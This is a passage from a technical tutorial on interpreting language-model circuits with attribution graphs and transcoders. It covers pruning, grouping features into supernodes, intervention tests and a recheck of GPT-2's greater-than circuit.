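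Pruning lowers completeness because the score counts everything removed as error. These figures are for one graph of another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", and again are not averages:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses very little, but cutting it from 55 to 27 loses a lot relative to the reading time it saves. When the circuit is unknown, it makes sense to start with the default and then check whether a larger graph adds any important nodes.

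### Pruning to a fixed number of features

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) limits the number of features instead, because describing more features takes more work. The method compares a prompt with a corrupted version of it. It multiplies the change in each feature's activation by the feature's decoder vectors, and uses gradients to estimate how much the result helps to restore the right answer. It then keeps the 50, 100 or 200 highest-scoring features on each prompt, counting a feature separately for each token where it is active.

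A second version, FAP-Synergy, re-ranks the features near the cutoff. It tests each one in pairs with features already selected, and promotes it if a pair's combined effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, this kept a feature for tokens starting with "J" that would otherwise have been cut, because the feature worked together with a later one for given names.

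The main test was indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The scores below measure how far the next-token probabilities of the pruned Llama model are from the original's (KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match):

| How features were selected | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
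| Largest activations | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Effect of replacing one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Gradient estimate | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Gradient estimate with re-ranking (FAP-Synergy) | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

FAP-Synergy scored as well with 50 features as the plain gradient estimate did with 75, leaving a third fewer features to interpret. The gain is modest, since scores varied between prompts by around 0.6. At 200 features, the two methods scored the same. Testing features one at a time worked well only for the smallest circuits, because other features often compensated for the missing one, so most features had no measurable effect.

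The gap between any sensible ranking and random selection is much larger. It took about 4,000 features picked at random from those active on the prompt to match 100 well-chosen ones. Nearly all active features can therefore be removed without much harm, but the few that remain don't explain everything. The best 50 recovered only 30% of the Llama model's preference for the right name and 34% of Gemma-2-2B's, and the best 200 recovered 43% and 55%.

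Chen and colleagues didn't compare their method with the influence-based pruning that Ameisen and colleagues use. Chen's method also needs a corrupted prompt, and choosing one requires some idea of which words matter. For an unknown circuit, a researcher could start with the influence matrix and switch to Chen's method once she has a hypothesis.

### Labelling and grouping the features

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues label features by hand, using the text that activates them, the tokens they promote and their connections in the graph. Early layers have many features that respond to particular words, and late layers have many that promote particular outputs, which are labelled "say X". These two kinds are the easiest to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work.

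Automatic labels are a useful starting point, though the team found human ones more reliable. A common mistake is to describe the text where a feature activates when its role is to make certain next tokens more likely. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reports that an older method labelled one Gemma-2-2B feature "citation numbers", although the token after its strongest activation was always "8". A newer method, which also gives the model writing the label a list of the tokens that come next, produced "say 8". Lin warns that the newer method may miss subtle patterns over longer passages, because it often relies on lists of tokens without their full context.

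The researcher then combines features that play the same role on the prompt into a supernode. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, "D", matters on this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so the researcher groups them into one supernode.

The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. The path from "Analytics" is roughly:

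> "Analytics" → say "_A" → say "DA_" → say "DAG" → the output "DAG"

The underscores stand for any letter, so the "say _A" feature promotes tokens with "A" in second place. Attention heads carry information about each word to the end of the prompt, where later features turn it into a letter in the right position. Each supernode also has a direct edge to the output that passes only through attention heads. Other features detect that the text is in an acronym and that the "N" is already there, and they also promote "DAG".

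"National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph can't show because the attention patterns are frozen. When they suppressed the features for each of the other words in the original model, the matching letter features weakened as the graph predicted.

To calculate an edge between supernodes, the team averages over the features in the target group, giving more weight to those that get more of their input from outside it:

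$$\text{edge}(T, S) = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} \text{ext}(t) \sum_{s \in S} A_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} \text{ext}(t)}$$

Here $\text{ext}(t)$ is the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from outside its group. Suppose one feature gets 0.8 of its input from group $S$ and the rest from its own group, while another gets 0.1 from $S$ and 0.9 from its own group. The plain average of the shares from $S$ is 0.45. The weighted average is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.72, because the second feature mostly amplifies the first and so gets less weight.

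### Where judgement enters

Two researchers could draw different circuits from the same graph by grouping its features differently. Ameisen and colleagues group features by the text that activates them, the tokens they promote or their edges, depending on which matters for their claim. This is reasonable, but it makes finding a grouping that supports a claim already in mind easier. For example, one feature in their "Michael Jordan" supernode activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. They kept it because its response to the name is what matters on that prompt.

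They also choose which supernodes to draw, and they leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognise a maths problem. They don't measure how much of the output the remaining features explain. The scores for a pruned graph therefore don't apply to the diagram drawn from it.

Labels can be wrong even when they look obvious. While studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 came next in the example texts. The feature was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They also had trouble telling apart features for rough sizes at different scales. They found these mistakes by running all 10,000 possible addition problems and plotting when each feature activated. They can't test every input for a feature about something like refusing a request,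 and they expect labeling errors there to be worse.

A researcher can reduce these risks by writing down her grouping rule before she labels the output features, and by asking someone else to group the features in the same graph. If the two groupings differ on an intermediate step, that step needs more evidence than the rest.

### Grouping features automatically

Annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or edges, but found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed. Several newer methods do better, at least on simple prompts.

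*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they respond to variations on the prompt. A language model writes four or five sentences with similar structure but different content. Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles, depending on whether it responds to one particular word, a family of related words, the whole context, or small words just before a word that it promotes. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

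The variations can correct a misleading first impression of a feature. One feature peaks on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the other sentences, it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before "capital", so the rules label it as a feature for saying "capital".

On that prompt, the method grouped 458 of the 1,182 features in Gemma-2-2B's graph into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotation of the same prompt scored 0.70 and 0.30 with only 21 features. Because the human version used so few features, its scores are the more striking result, and the method's higher scores don't show that the automatic groups are better.

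A better test is whether the groups can change the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one item, such as a city, its state and the state's capital, and amplified the groups for another. They counted a success if the model's continuation contained the first piece of the new answer. As controls, they used random features matched for number and layer, and the most influential features with the same total influence:

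| Question | Pairs | Grouped features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups clearly contain information that influence alone doesn't provide. In a smaller test of 49 swaps to Texas, the groups succeeded 40 times and the hand-made Texas groups 38 times. However, a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, at whichever strength a search found best, so these rates are close to the best the method can do. Some of the amplified features also promote the answer directly, so a successful swap is weaker evidence that the method has grouped the intermediate steps correctly. All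 four tasks involve recalling two linked facts. Birardi and Paulo also didn't measure how much the results depend on the thresholds in their rules.

*ADAG* uses the graph itself to cluster features that have similar inputs and similar effects on the output. It separates features that respond to the same things but push the output in opposite directions. If these were grouped into one supernode, their effects would partly cancel when a researcher steered it.

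*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* takes the simplest approach: it gives a language model the feature descriptions and asks it to form groups. The paper compares these groups with those in 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a second model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It chose correctly 81% of the time for the automatic groups (using the 50 most influential features) and 67% of the time for the human ones. This test favours groups made from descriptions alone, because people also use a feature's position and connections. When the task was to recognise text that activates the group, both kinds of group scored 82%.

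The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. It costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. On arithmetic, where human labels also went wrong, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

Tracing an output takes so little work that researchers can search for behaviours nobody has thought to look for. The same paper annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had a language model rate how interesting they were. Of the ten that people then reviewed, two seemed worth reporting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The paper suggests that the model was planning ahead to name a river. That is plausible, since the model went on to write "Fork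 of the Flathead River", but "North Fork" is a common name for a river branch, and the features might just reflect that association. Suppressing the river features and checking whether the model still writes "Fork" would show whether they contribute to the choice.

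## Testing a proposed circuit by intervening in the model

Suppressing the river features would test only whether they help to produce "Fork". It wouldn't show that they represent rivers, or that Gemma was planning ahead. A circuit diagram combines several kinds of claim, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| This feature means X | Predict its activation on new text, including weak activations and near misses | It activates on near misses, or on unrelated text at low strength |
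| A drives B | Suppress A in the original model and measure B | B barely changes |
| These parts matter | Ablate them and measure the output | The output barely changes and no backup explains why |
| These parts are enough | Ablate everything else | The behaviour disappears |
| The effect is specific | Repeat the test with matched or random features | The other features have the same effect |
| This is the mechanism | Find an intervention for which a rival explanation predicts a different result | The result fits the rival |

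The first test needs only new text, but it is easy to do badly. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A feature correctly labeled "say 'during'" would be active on all twelve. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, so that label would have been too broad for any of them.

The other tests change something inside the original model. Running them on the transcoders alone would mostly show how the transcoders work.

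### Changing a feature

Researchers ablate a component, or remove its contribution, by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or to its value on a different input (resampling). The choice of method can determine the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Zero is a more natural choice for transcoder features than for neurons because transcoder features are inactive on most tokens.

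Steering generalizes ablation by multiplying the feature's activation by a factor $M$. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 ablates the feature, and -1 reverses its contribution. If feature A contributes 3.0 to a later feature's input, ablating A lowers that input by 3.0, and steering A with a factor of -1 lowers it by 6.0. Ameisen and colleagues use -1 for most of their tests because ablation often has too little effect on the output.

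Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers, so the researcher also has to decide where to make the change. The obvious method, adding the change to each layer's output as the model runs, can count the feature's effect twice.

Suppose a CLT feature writes 1.0 to the MLP output at layer 2 and another 1.0 at layer 3, both in the same direction. In the original model, the layer 3 MLP produces its 1.0 only because it detects what layer 2 wrote. If a researcher subtracts 1.0 at layer 2, the layer 3 output falls to zero on its own. If she also subtracts the feature's contribution at layer 3, the output there becomes -1.0, which reverses the feature's effect at that layer instead of removing it.

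Constrained patching avoids this. The researcher first runs the model normally and records every MLP's output. For each layer $\ell$ in a chosen range, she then calculates:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y_{\text{rec}}^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

Here $y_{\text{rec}}^{\ell}$ is the recorded output, $a_s$ is the feature's original activation, and $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is its decoder vector for that layer. She holds the MLPs in the range at these values and lets the later layers run as usual. In the example, both layers go from 1.0 to 0, as intended.

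The disadvantage is that the feature can't have any indirect effects inside the range. The test leaves out some of what the feature writes if the range ends too early, and overwrites the steps the researcher wants to observe if the range ends too late. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" affect the output mostly through "say" features in layer 13 and beyond, so Ameisen and colleagues expected that extending the range past layer 13 would weaken the effect of suppressing "Analytics". They checked this by running the test for each end layer.

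Iterative patching recalculates the transcoder features inside the range after each change, so it includes the change's indirect effects on other features there. But it encodes and decodes the features repeatedly, so errors can build up. According to Hanna and colleagues, the circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. Two researchers who suppress the same feature may get different results just because they used different patching methods, so a report of an intervention should name the method and the layers.

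### Effects that the method guarantees

The second test in the table, suppressing A and measuring B, can provide almost no evidence for the circuit. If there is a direct edge from A to B and the researcher holds attention fixed, B's input has to change by roughly the amount in the graph, because both numbers come from the same decoder and encoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues note that agreement is guaranteed when the patched range ends at B's own layer.

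The informative measurements are further down the chain from the intervention. Suppose a graph has the chain A → B → C → the output "DAG", and a researcher suppresses A. B drops automatically, so its drop doesn't test the graph. Whether C and the output also fall depends on how the original MLPs respond to the change, so measuring them can show that the graph is wrong.

### Suppressing digits in 36+59

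Ameisen and colleagues' addition example shows how much interventions can establish. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. In the graph, one path computes the last digit, running from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 ("_6" and "_9"), through a feature for adding such numbers, to features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum from the rough sizes of the two numbers.

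The researchers steered each group by -1. Suppressing "_6" or "_9" also suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the features for a sum of around 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough sizes weakened the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

These two results are strong evidence for separate paths. If addition were a single fragile process, in which disturbing any part damages the whole, each intervention should have weakened both paths.

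The new answers are harder to interpret. With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still 9, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had replaced the missing 6 with a second 9. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such numerology "must be taken with a grain of salt".

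From the first intervention alone, it would have been easy to conclude that the model follows a substitution rule, but the second, which took only a few seconds more, contradicted this. The interventions support the claim that "_6" helps determine the last digit, but they don't show how the model chooses a digit when that feature is reversed.

### How well graphs predict interventions

A few successful examples could be lucky or carefully chosen, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader checks on their 18-layer model.

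In the first test, they ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. This supports using influence to prune graphs.

In a second check, on pairs of features, the researchers ablated each feature over its own layer and the next two, and compared the effect on later features with the influence in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. This is fairly strong, but the graph's ranking still accounts for only about half of the variation in the ranking of real effects (0.72 squared is 0.52). The correlation may also overstate the agreement, since some of the pairs have direct edges that the method nearly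 guarantees. The check also doesn't test the signs of effects, because it compared only absolute sizes.

The third check compared the local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change in both, with attention fixed, and compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of $c$, the smallest error that rescaling one of them can achieve is:

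$$1 - c^2 = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

Nearly all of the error at this point is therefore in the direction of the shift and very little in its size.

The discrepancies compound over later layers. The predicted direction of the change gets gradually less accurate, and its predicted size can be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors come from freezing the normalisation divisors, which would otherwise adjust to the change. A bigger CLT doesn't help, as the largest ones were slightly less faithful. Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities close to those of CLTs. Predictions are therefore reasonably good for the next few layers but poor for distant ones, which is a problem because most interesting circuits run from the early layers to the output.

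*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) describes another reason for such errors. An attribution graph includes only features that were active before the intervention, but an intervention can change which features are active. Li studied TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that turned on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the total change, measured by squared size.

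For one pair of SAEs, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739 in predicting the new activations, where predicting no change would score 1. Li's version adds the predicted change to every feature's score and picks the top $k$ again, which cut the error to 0.121. However, in a test of subject-verb agreement, it was worse at predicting the effect on the model's choice of verb form. Switching features on and off exaggerated the change in the model's actual activations.

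This matters for any test that measures B after suppressing A. In a TopK transcoder, B can drop to zero because another feature has narrowly overtaken it, even though the model's own activations have hardly changed. Researchers can check for this by looking at B's score before the TopK cutoff. The problem is much smaller with plain ReLU features, which fade out gradually. In the ReLU SAEs that Li tested, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change.

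### Choices that make a circuit look better

Ameisen and colleagues list several weaknesses in their own interventions. Most later work has the same ones.

Interventions usually change a whole supernode, a labeled group of features, at once. If suppressing six features lowers the output, perhaps only one of them matters, and it may be the one that fits the group's label least well. Leaving each feature out of the suppression in turn would show which ones produce the effect.

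For each supernode, they also choose the range of layers that has the largest effect on the output. Picking the best of many results exaggerates the effect, even if the choice seems sensible. If ten layer ranges each gave only independent random noise, the largest result would average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Effects at neighbouring layers are similar, so the real exaggeration is probably smaller, but it isn't zero. To account for this, a researcher can choose the layers on one prompt and test them on others, or search for the best layers for the control features too. Birardi and Paulo similarly gave their random and high-influence controls the same search over steering strength as the labelled groups, so the search alone can't explain the large gap between the controls and the labelled groups.

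Holding attention fixed is a third problem. In normal use, suppressing a feature might make a head attend to a different word, which might help the model recover the right answer or make it lose the answer altogether. Ameisen and colleagues held attention fixed in their tests, so neither could happen. Birardi and Paulo left attention free, which makes their successful swaps better evidence about the model's normal behaviour. But they added the scaled decoder vectors at several later layers, so they may have counted some effects twice. Running a test both with attention fixed and with it free takes little extra time. If the effect appears only with attention fixed, the circuit is missing something important.

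The last weakness is that strong steering can put the model in a state it wouldn't otherwise reach. Even a factor of -1 does this, because a transcoder feature never has a negative activation in normal use, and stronger factors are common. Ameisen and colleagues needed a factor of -5 to see a clear effect from suppressing the single "say _A" feature in the acronym circuit, since -1 had only a minor effect. Hanna and colleagues changed Gemma-2-2B's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by multiplying the Texas features by -4 and setting the California features to 10 times their usual activation. Birardi and Paulo start at a factor of 20 for the features they amplify.

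Overcompensating by steering features to negative values can be reasonable, because the features on a graph usually capture only part of a mechanism and removing them leaves the rest active. But very strong steering can also change the answer in ways unrelated to the circuit. Plotting the effect against the steering factor helps to separate these cases. An effect that grows steadily as the factor falls from 1 through 0 to -1 is much more convincing than one that appears suddenly at -5. Steering random features at the same strength shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the intervention.

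### Parts that matter and parts that are enough

Ablation can miss a component that the model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. When $X$ is 1, ablating either node alone has no effect, because the other still makes the output 1. A researcher who tests one node at a time would conclude that neither matters.

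Testing for sufficiency leads to a different mistake. If she keeps A and removes B, the circuit still gives the right output for every input, so A seems to be the whole explanation. But the same happens if she keeps B and removes A. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since A and B are the same size.

Intervening on single nodes can show which proposed circuit is correct, if the full model is compared with each circuit. Suppose nodes A and B can each make the model output 1 when $X$ is 1. If A is set to 0 while $X$ is 1, the full model still outputs 1, but a circuit containing only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full model under every single-node intervention. In a transcoder circuit, if ablating a feature has a surprisingly small effect, that is a reason to look for a backup feature and ablate the two together.

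Sufficiency tests on real circuits often give low scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in one study of feature circuits, the circuits the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means fully reproducing the model's behaviour. Larger circuits can score higher, but the researchers didn't interpret those.

The result also depends on what "everything else" includes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of testing circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. The lenient test keeps all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, while the strict test keeps only the connections that are part of the circuit. The lenient test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

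A researcher using transcoders faces a similar choice about error terms. These come from a run of the full model on the same prompt, so they may already contain part of the answer. If she leaves them in place while removing the features outside the circuit, the circuit may look sufficient only because of them. She should report results both with the error terms at their recorded values and with them ablated.

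### Whether another analysis would find the same circuit

Many different circuits for the same behaviour can pass all these tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows this in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many of its circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

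*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that the same should happen in large models, and proves that under certain assumptions several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to one task. The basic idea is that even a few connections have many possible subsets, and twenty connections have about a million. The effects of the connections in each subset add up to a total effect on the output, and with so many subsets, some totals will be nearly equal. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, these small differences don't change it.

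*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in pre-trained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. This seems to conflict with the theorem, since a clear margin should make alternatives easier to find, but the two papers may be counting different kinds of alternative. The result is a reason to study prompts on which the model is confident.

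Even if a best circuit exists, a researcher with limited data may not find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They measured the exact causal effect of each connection in GPT2-small on individual inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half the mean, so a connection that matters a lot on one prompt may matter much less on the next. When they used a fast gradient-based approximation instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

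They then searched for circuits repeatedly on different data, and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either:

| How the data changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples (bootstrap) | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New examples from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
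| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's. Two circuits of the same size share about 72% of their connections if their Jaccard index is 0.561, and about 89% if it is 0.8. Resampling old examples gives worse results than using new ones because a bootstrap sample is drawn with replacement, so it contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which makes it a harder test.

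The method's settings mattered even more. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how the method combined scores and replaced activations produced a circuit that shared only 3 connections with the typical circuit. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so their overlap was 0.086. Both versions had about the same error.

Makou and colleagues argue that such differences may not matter. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D A B C" and has to continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but each worked about as well on the other kind of token. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect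 a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did find different circuits for the two rules.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and reached the opposite conclusion, that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two results are compatible if changes in the data mostly swap one redundant connection for another, while changes in the method change what the circuit explains. Either way, low overlap between two circuits doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms. To find out, the researcher has to run each circuit on the other's prompts.

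Méloux's and Makou's teams studied connections between heads and MLPs, so their figures don't carry over directly to transcoders. An attribution graph is the same every time for a fixed transcoder and prompt, but it can change with the wording of the prompt, the pruning threshold and the transcoder. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that attribution graphs for the same concept share a stable core of features across prompts. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that most transcoder features have no close match in a second training run, which makes graphs from different runs hard to compare. Li found that when a graph is transferred from one SAE to another trained from a different seed, much of what is lost involves features just below the activation cutoff, so some apparent disagreements between runs may reflect only small differences in activation.

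### A minimum standard for a new circuit

When the researchers already know roughly what a circuit should look like, a failed test often points to a mistake. With a circuit that nobody has described before, they have no such check, and a plausible story is easy to find. Before claiming such a circuit, a researcher should do at least the following:

1. **Write down the predictions first.** They should cover the grouping of features, the layers, the steering factor, and which features and outputs should rise or fall. Anything she changes after seeing the results needs a test on fresh prompts.
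2. **Test the labels on new text.** This includes weak activations and near misses for every feature that the explanation depends on.
3. **Confirm an indirect effect in the original model.** Suppressing a feature should change something at least two steps later, in the predicted direction, with attention free as well as fixed.
4. **Include matched controls.** These should be random features with the same number, layers and typical activation, and a second set with the same influence on the output. They should get the same search over layers and strengths.
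5. **Show the effect at several strengths.** The range should include plain ablation.
6. **Measure how much of the behaviour the final diagram reproduces.** A low figure is acceptable if she reports it and describes the circuit as partial.
7. **Repeat the analysis.** She should use paraphrased prompts and at least one other transcoder, or the nearest neurons. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples for circuits found on a dataset. For a single-prompt graph, it makes more sense to check whether the same groups appear and whether suppressing them has the same effect.
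8. **Test a rival explanation.** In the Dallas example, the obvious rival is that the model goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" and that the Texas features are a by-product. Both explanations predict that suppressing "Dallas" lowers "Austin". Only the two-step explanation predicts that replacing Texas with California produces "Sacramento", provided that the California features don't promote that word directly.

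The eighth item is especially important for circuits from CLTs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which a CLT represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step connections, while still matching the model's behaviour. A direct edge in the graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skips the intermediate step. To test this, the researcher can look for the missing step with per-layer transcoders and suppress it in the original model. If the output changes as expected for a multi-step computation, the direct edge was a shortcut in the transcoder.

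## Checking the method on mechanisms already known

Before tracing an unknown circuit, a researcher can run the same steps on one that others have worked out by different means. If her trace misses an important part of that circuit, something is wrong with the transcoder or the tracing, and she can look for the problem before relying on either.

Recovering a known circuit is limited evidence that the method will work on unknown ones. The circuits people have already mapped tend to be easy ones, in small models and on short prompts with a clear right answer. Knowing the circuit in advance also makes it easier to spot features that fit it. If the transcoder analysis disagrees with the earlier account, either could be wrong, since the earlier account may be incomplete.

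Two groups have checked transcoders on the same behaviour, GPT2-small's ability to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. This behaviour suits transcoders because the model compares the years in its MLPs. Success here is little evidence of how well transcoders work on behaviours that depend mainly on attention.

### The circuit found without transcoders

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested the model on 10,000 sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with different nouns, centuries and years. They scored each answer in two ways. If $YY$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit ending $y$, the scores are:

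$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

GPT2-small averaged 81.7% on the first score and 6.0% on the second.

The second score is needed because a model can do well on the first without using the start year. A model that always spread its probability evenly over the endings 61 to 99 would average about 61% on the first score across start years from 02 to 98, but its cutoff sharpness would be almost zero.

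To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues used path patching, which changes the model's input along only one chosen path. For example, they could alter what MLP10 (in the eleventh layer, since numbering starts at zero) sends directly to the output without altering what it sends to MLP11. They replaced the start year with one ending in "01", so a component that normally promotes years after 32 instead promotes years after 01, including many wrong ones. The resulting drop in the probability difference shows how much that path contributes.

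The resulting circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLPs. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the prompt. At that position, MLP9 and MLP10 promote all years after the start year, while MLP11 promotes roughly the next 50.

When only this circuit received the real start year and everything else received "01", the model still scored 72.7%, about 89% of its original score. When only the circuit received "01", the score fell to -36.6%, meaning the model favoured wrong years. The circuit therefore accounts for most of the behaviour, though finding it took a long series of experiments designed for this one task.

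### Retracing the circuit with transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues began with a greedy path search on a single prompt. The search gave high scores to features in the transcoder for MLP10, which got their input from earlier features through attention head 1 of layer 9. This matched earlier patching results, which had identified both MLP10 and that attention head as important.

They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and ranked the MLP10 features by how much their activation varied. This is a sensible way to find relevant features, because a feature that is equally active for every start year carries no information about the year. The top features' strongest inputs through that same head came from first-layer features whose de-embeddings were mostly two-digit numbers.

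The fixed weights, which don't depend on any prompt, also pointed to first-layer features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, about 0.2%, are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is probably the best evidence in the case study that virtual weights can reveal part of a real mechanism.

To see what each feature does to the answer, they used direct logit attribution. If $a(YY)$ is the feature's activation for a given start year and $u_{ZZ}$ is the unembedding vector of the ending $ZZ$, the feature's direct effect is:

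$$\text{effect}(YY, ZZ) = a(YY) \times \left(f_{\text{dec}} \cdot u_{ZZ}\right)$$

The three features that varied most each responded to start years in a certain range, promoted later endings and suppressed earlier ones.

The formula also shows why the model needs several such features. The second factor is the same for every start year, so a feature promotes the same endings whenever it is active and can't move the cutoff from 37 to 62. But if one feature is active for start years in the thirties and promotes endings above 40, and another is active for the sixties and promotes endings above 70, together they produce a cutoff that roughly follows the start year. Adding narrower features would make the cutoff sharper.

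### What the ablation test shows

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoder features with MLP10's neurons. They took the 100 features and the 100 neurons with the most variable activations, set all but the top $k$ of each to zero, and measured the probability difference.

With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features did better than the same number of neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature, tc10[5315]. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model.

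Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that tc10[5315] does harm because it promotes all years about equally, but this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the later years have a total probability of 0.6, the earlier ones 0.2 and all other tokens 0.2, so the probability difference is 0.4. Doubling the weight of every year relative to the other tokens changes the first two totals to about 0.67 and 0.22, which raises the difference to about 0.44. The harm may instead come through MLP11, which also receives the feature's output, or through the final normalisation, which shrinks everything else in the residual stream when one component is large.

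This is a useful warning for work on unknown circuits. A researcher who stopped at 24 features would have reported a much worse circuit than one who stopped at 23, and without a known answer to compare it with, she might not have asked why. Plotting performance against the number of features would at least have shown her the drop.

The comparison is probably biased against neurons, because many of them are never close to zero on these prompts, and setting them to zero may disrupt the model more than removing transcoder features does. Replacing them with their averages would have been fairer. The test also used only the probability difference, so it doesn't show whether the handful of features reproduced the sharp cutoff or just a general preference for large numbers.

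### Goodfire's replication with a cross-layer transcoder

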